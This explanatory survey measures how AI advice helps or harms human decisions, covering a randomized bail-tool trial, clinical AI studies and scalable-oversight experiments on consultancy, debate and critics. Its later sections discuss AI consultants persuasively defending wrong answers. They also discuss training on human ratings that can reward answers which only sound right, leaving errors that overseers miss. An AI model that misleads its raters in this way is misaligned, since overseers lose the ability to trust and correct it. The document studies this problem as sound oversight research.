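| Decision and outcome | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 590 | 570 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 170 | 150 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 240 | 280 |

Because the court formed the groups at random, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If 20 fewer of them received one when judges saw the recommendation, 20 more must have received unnecessary cash bail:

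**change in unnecessary bail = right signature bonds without the recommendation − right signature bonds with it**

(Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), the journal version, print this step with the sign reversed, but their final formula is correct.)

The recommendation also prevented 20 wrong signature bonds, so the total number of errors did not change. The conclusion could change if researchers count an unnecessary bail decision as more or less serious than a wrong signature bond.

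#### What the method assumes

Besides random assignment, the method requires that the recommendation affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice between bail and bond. This assumption would fail if a judge told defendants about their scores and this changed how they behaved. It could also fail if the recommendation changed other conditions of release that the analysis ignores, such as monitoring.

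The comparison is also valid only if judges' decisions aren't influenced by whether they saw recommendations in earlier cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. But a judge who learns how the tool works could apply the same reasoning when the recommendation is hidden, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

#### What happened in Dane County

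Across 1,891 cases, the tool's recommendations did not significantly change how often judges made the right decision. Judges agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and 75.5% when they could. As with the agreement fraction described earlier, most of this agreement would have occurred without the advice.

These two results allow a rough split. When a decision has only two options, a switch to right advice raises both agreement and accuracy, while a switch to wrong advice raises agreement and lowers accuracy. Therefore:

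**total gain, p·b = (rise in agreement + rise in accuracy) / 2**

**total harm, (1 − p)·h = (rise in agreement − rise in accuracy) / 2**

Agreement rose by 5.6 points and accuracy hardly changed, so the recommendations corrected about 28 decisions in every 1,000 (the gain) and made about 28 correct ones wrong (the harm). Both figures are very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the rise in agreement alone runs from about 2 to 10 points.

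Ben-Michael and colleagues also analyzed recommendations for cash bail and for a signature bond separately, and found no significant evidence that seeing either kind helped judges override the tool correctly. They then searched for the cases in which judges should see the tool's advice. For new criminal activity, the best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high risk scores and a warning of violence, but this would reduce errors by only about one percentage point.

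The method can also estimate a range for how well the tool would do alone. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges who couldn't see its recommendation imposed it in 25%. Following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. The large language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges when given the same information.

This is consistent with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations without adjusting them. A tool that recommends bail more often will usually recommend more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants well.

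The trial's final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of defendants committed new offences when the court had the tool's output and 27% when it didn't. Missed court dates and time in jail didn't differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The tool did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even perfect advice could have prevented little misconduct. They also mention that prosecutors and defence lawyers could see the tool's output. A lawyer could have told a defendant about it, and Ben-Michael's method assumes that this kind of influence does not occur.

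### Clinical deployments

It is hard to find reports that split the results of a clinical deployment by whether the AI's advice was right, though some may exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* reviews seven implementations, all of which performed worse than published results had suggested. Their AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, was 5% to 31% lower. These figures measure the tools alone, so they don't show how doctors responded to the extra errors.

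Some studies outside routine care report who was right when doctors and the AI disagreed. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* did so in Singapore for doctors at three levels of experience. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* did so for children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones break easily.

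| Who disagreed with the AI | Disagreements | AI right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants reading mammograms | 319 | 55% | 45% |
| Senior residents reading mammograms | 380 | 63% | 37% |
| Junior residents reading mammograms | 838 | 67% | 33% |
| At least five radiologists looking for fractures | 86 | 12% | 88% |

The AI was right in 12% to 67% of disagreements, so a hospital would need its own figures. The fracture study is an extreme case because it counted only images on which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI.

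A hospital could measure the gain and the harm by recording the AI's output on every scan but hiding it from readers on a random selection. Both groups would contain about the same share of cancers, so if readers found more with the AI, they must have missed fewer. Sorting the cancers by whether the AI had flagged them would show how much its correct warnings helped readers and how much its misses hurt them.

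### How the field compares with the laboratory

The judges in Dane County moved towards the tool's recommendations about as much as people do in experiments. Advice raised agreement with the tool by 5.6 points in Dane County. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the gain from right advice and the harm from wrong advice imply a rise of about 5.5 points. Right advice accounted for about 4.2 of those 5.5 points, but only about half of the rise in Dane County. If the tool was as poor at judging risk as Danser and colleagues suspect, this could explain why similar behaviour produced a benefit in the experiments and none in court.

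The override study also fits the laboratory pattern, in which people usually do worse than the AI alone. The hotline results are more encouraging, but the hotline staff could check the original records, an independent source that many laboratory participants lack.

None of these field studies found a drop in accuracy nearly as large as the one among Dratsch's radiologists when the AI's advice was wrong. Sánchez warns against applying the radiologists' figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. But the field studies can't rule out such large effects in medicine, because they cover courts and a hotline, where the tools gave simple risk scores. A doctor may respond quite differently to a language model that explains its diagnosis.

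## What does the split show when people use AI help to judge an AI's answers?

When people judge answers they can't fully check, a single AI arguing for its answer helps them if it is right but does little to help them notice when it is wrong. In some experiments, people or weaker AI judges did better when they also had an independent critic, or saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. But the AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a capable model would be, so the results are a poor guide to how well people can supervise such a model.

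### Why raters need help, and how the help can fail

Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the training rewards answers that only sound right. *Scalable oversight* is research on ways to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, for example by giving raters an AI assistant. But a rater who accepts the assistant's mistakes will reward wrong answers.

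In an early experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did much better than either the model alone or people without its help (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). This average doesn't show what happened when the model was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

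### Consultancy and debate

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and a judge questions that AI before deciding. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers. Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone reviewing a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

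Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half, whatever it would have chosen itself. Because chance or the design decides which questions get wrong advice, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong consultants equals b + h, as in Gaube's experiment. When half of the consultants are wrong, the average also shows by how much the gain exceeds the harm:

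average accuracy with a consultant − unaided accuracy = (b − h) / 2

Debate doesn't split into cases of right and wrong advice, because one side always argues for the right answer. Researchers get a single accuracy figure unless they treat one debater's answer as the advice.

### The first experiments with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked human judges difficult questions about short stories they had not read. The consultants and debaters had the full story and could show the judge short, software-verified quotations from it. Some consultants and debaters were people, mostly members of a university debating team, and others were GPT-4.

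When human experts made the arguments, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. When GPT-4 made them, the difference was not significant (78% in debates and 80% in consultancies). The next table splits the consultancies by whether the advice was right or wrong. Before hearing any arguments, judges nearly always put the chance of each answer at close to 50%, so the gain and the harm are measured against an unaided accuracy of 50%.

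| Consultant | Accuracy when the consultant was right | Accuracy when the consultant was wrong | Gain, b | Harm, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 88% | 60% | 38 | −10 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 24 | −37 |

(The 88% assumes equal numbers of right and wrong consultants.)

The harm is negative in both rows, so judges did better than guessing even when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Judges knew the consultant might be lying, and the quotations gave them information about the story. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 points, so the surprising result that judges did better when GPT-4 was wrong could be due to chance.

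In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with GPT-4-Turbo and 21 human judges. Accuracy was 60% without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Judges did worse with wrong consultants than with right ones. The 18-point improvement from consultancy means that the gain from right consultants (b) exceeds the loss from wrong ones (h) by 36 points. Since b can't be more than 40, h is at most about 4. This bound is approximate because the unaided figure comes from a separate set of questions.

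People in these experiments knew almost nothing to begin with, so wrong consultants mostly failed to help them. A wrong consultant could do much more harm to a rater who would usually be right without help.

Khan and colleagues also studied why judges made mistakes. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong decision, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

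More persuasive AIs also affected the two methods differently. Khan and colleagues had the models write several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With AI judges, this helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, so average accuracy fell. In debates, it helped the side with the right answer more, and accuracy rose.

### When the AI chooses which answer to defend

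In everyday use, an AI normally argues for the answer it considers best. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges instead of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the consultant or debater on nine sets of questions, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because half of its advice is wrong. Most judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but otherwise debate made little or no consistent difference.

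They then looked only at the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. Its choice was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges could barely tell the consultant's right answers from its wrong ones, accepting both at about the same rate.

When the model instead had to defend its chosen answer against an opponent, judges accepted that answer less often. Their accuracy was slightly lower when the answer was right and much higher when it was wrong. Judges were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but whether this raises their average accuracy depends on how often the model is right.

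Judges also found it harder to catch the model's own mistakes than wrong answers the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the model gets wrong are simply harder. If so, the judges might have got many of them wrong without help too, and low accuracy on them would overstate the harm done by the help.

#### A critic that can agree

Making a model defend an answer it considers wrong can make consultancy look worse than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by letting one model propose its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

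Defending a solution made judges more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. In three of the five model pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions when a critic was added, and rejected about the same share of the right ones. Most interventions described earlier failed to reduce acceptance of wrong answers without also increasing rejection of right ones.

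The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In these, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion rather than check it. Where the critic did help, further rounds of argument after its first comment added nothing. These explanations are tentative because there were only five pairings.

### Newer experiments with people

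Results from AI judges may not apply to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge gave an answer before and after reading the arguments.

| Human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
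| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but these judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could be regression to the mean. With about 90 judges, the final 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. Half of the consultants were wrong, so the flat result for consultancy means that the correct consultants helped about as much as the wrong ones harmed, but it doesn't show how large either effect was.

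Debate helped some AI judges, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse with it. Carro and colleagues split its results by whether they had instructed it to start with a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate raised its accuracy slightly when the belief was true (from 91% to 93%) and lowered it when the belief was false (from 13% to 8%). This split shows whether arguments correct a judge's existing mistakes, not whether right or wrong advice influences the judge.

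The effect of wrong advice also depends on how confident people already are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of the answer, language models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Raters who need help are usually unsure, so persuasive errors are likely to affect them most.

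Asking raters how confident they are may not reveal the problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views and stayed wrong about a claim, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

### Which help works for fact-checkers?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help on a realistic rating task at Google DeepMind, in which people checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average rater working alone.

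The researchers let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and gave people the 280 on which it was least sure. On these, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
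| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Significantly higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| All of these, with confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No significant change | No significant change |

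The fullest displays produced the largest gains from correct advice, 13 to 15 points, but did not significantly change average accuracy. If the average stayed exactly the same, the harm from wrong advice would be about 20 points. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised the average. The gain was 8 points, with no sign of harm.

The AI's verdict can be wrong even when its quotations are accurate and useful. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for raters who never saw the verdict. In the "AI wrong" column, the AI may have misinterpreted good evidence. If so, that column doesn't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading.

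The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, when unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered average accuracy. This fits the general rule that skilled people can gain less from right advice and lose more from wrong advice.

#### The errors nobody reviewed

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw the quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, better than the AI alone. Some of the improvement over unaided raters may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

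The AI made about 236 errors on the full set, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed. The other 125 or so were on sentences where the AI was more confident, and the combined system accepted the AI's answers automatically. Those errors make up roughly three quarters of all that remained, and better help for raters can't correct them because the raters never see them.

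### What balanced experiments can't show about capable models

If half of the advice in a test is wrong, the test gives equal weight to people's accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. This can change which method looks best. Suppose a single AI advises the people in the running example, and they get 80% right when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. Suppose also that when the AI defends the same answers in a debate against an opponent, people get 72% right when the AI is right and 65% when it is wrong.

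| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Accuracy with a single AI | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| 20% | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| 5% | 78.3% | 71.7% |

Debate does better on the balanced test but worse at both lower error rates. It might still be better if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues argue that this is true in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the example, when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, debate leads people to reject 1.6 extra right answers for every extra wrong answer they catch. At a 5% error rate, they reject 7.6.

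The table also doesn't show how people can become complacent when errors are rare. A judge who expects lies half the time has good reason to question everything, so balanced experiments may underestimate how often people would accept a capable model's errors.

A model's own errors may also differ from assigned ones. A consultant assigned a wrong answer has to defend it even when the evidence against it is obvious. A capable model is more likely to be wrong on questions where the evidence is hard to find or interpret, and it may present its answer without seeming evasive. Training on human ratings could make this worse by removing the errors that raters notice and leaving those they miss. Kenton's results support the concern that a model's own errors are harder to catch, but they cover only AI judges and a model that was wrong on 12% to 29% of questions.

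Testing people on a capable model's own errors would require a very large set of answers. If the model is right 99% of the time, researchers have to check about 5,000 answers to find 50 errors. Mistakes in the standard would matter even more than in the earlier example. If the standard is again wrong 2% of the time, about two thirds of the answers that researchers classify as errors would be right.
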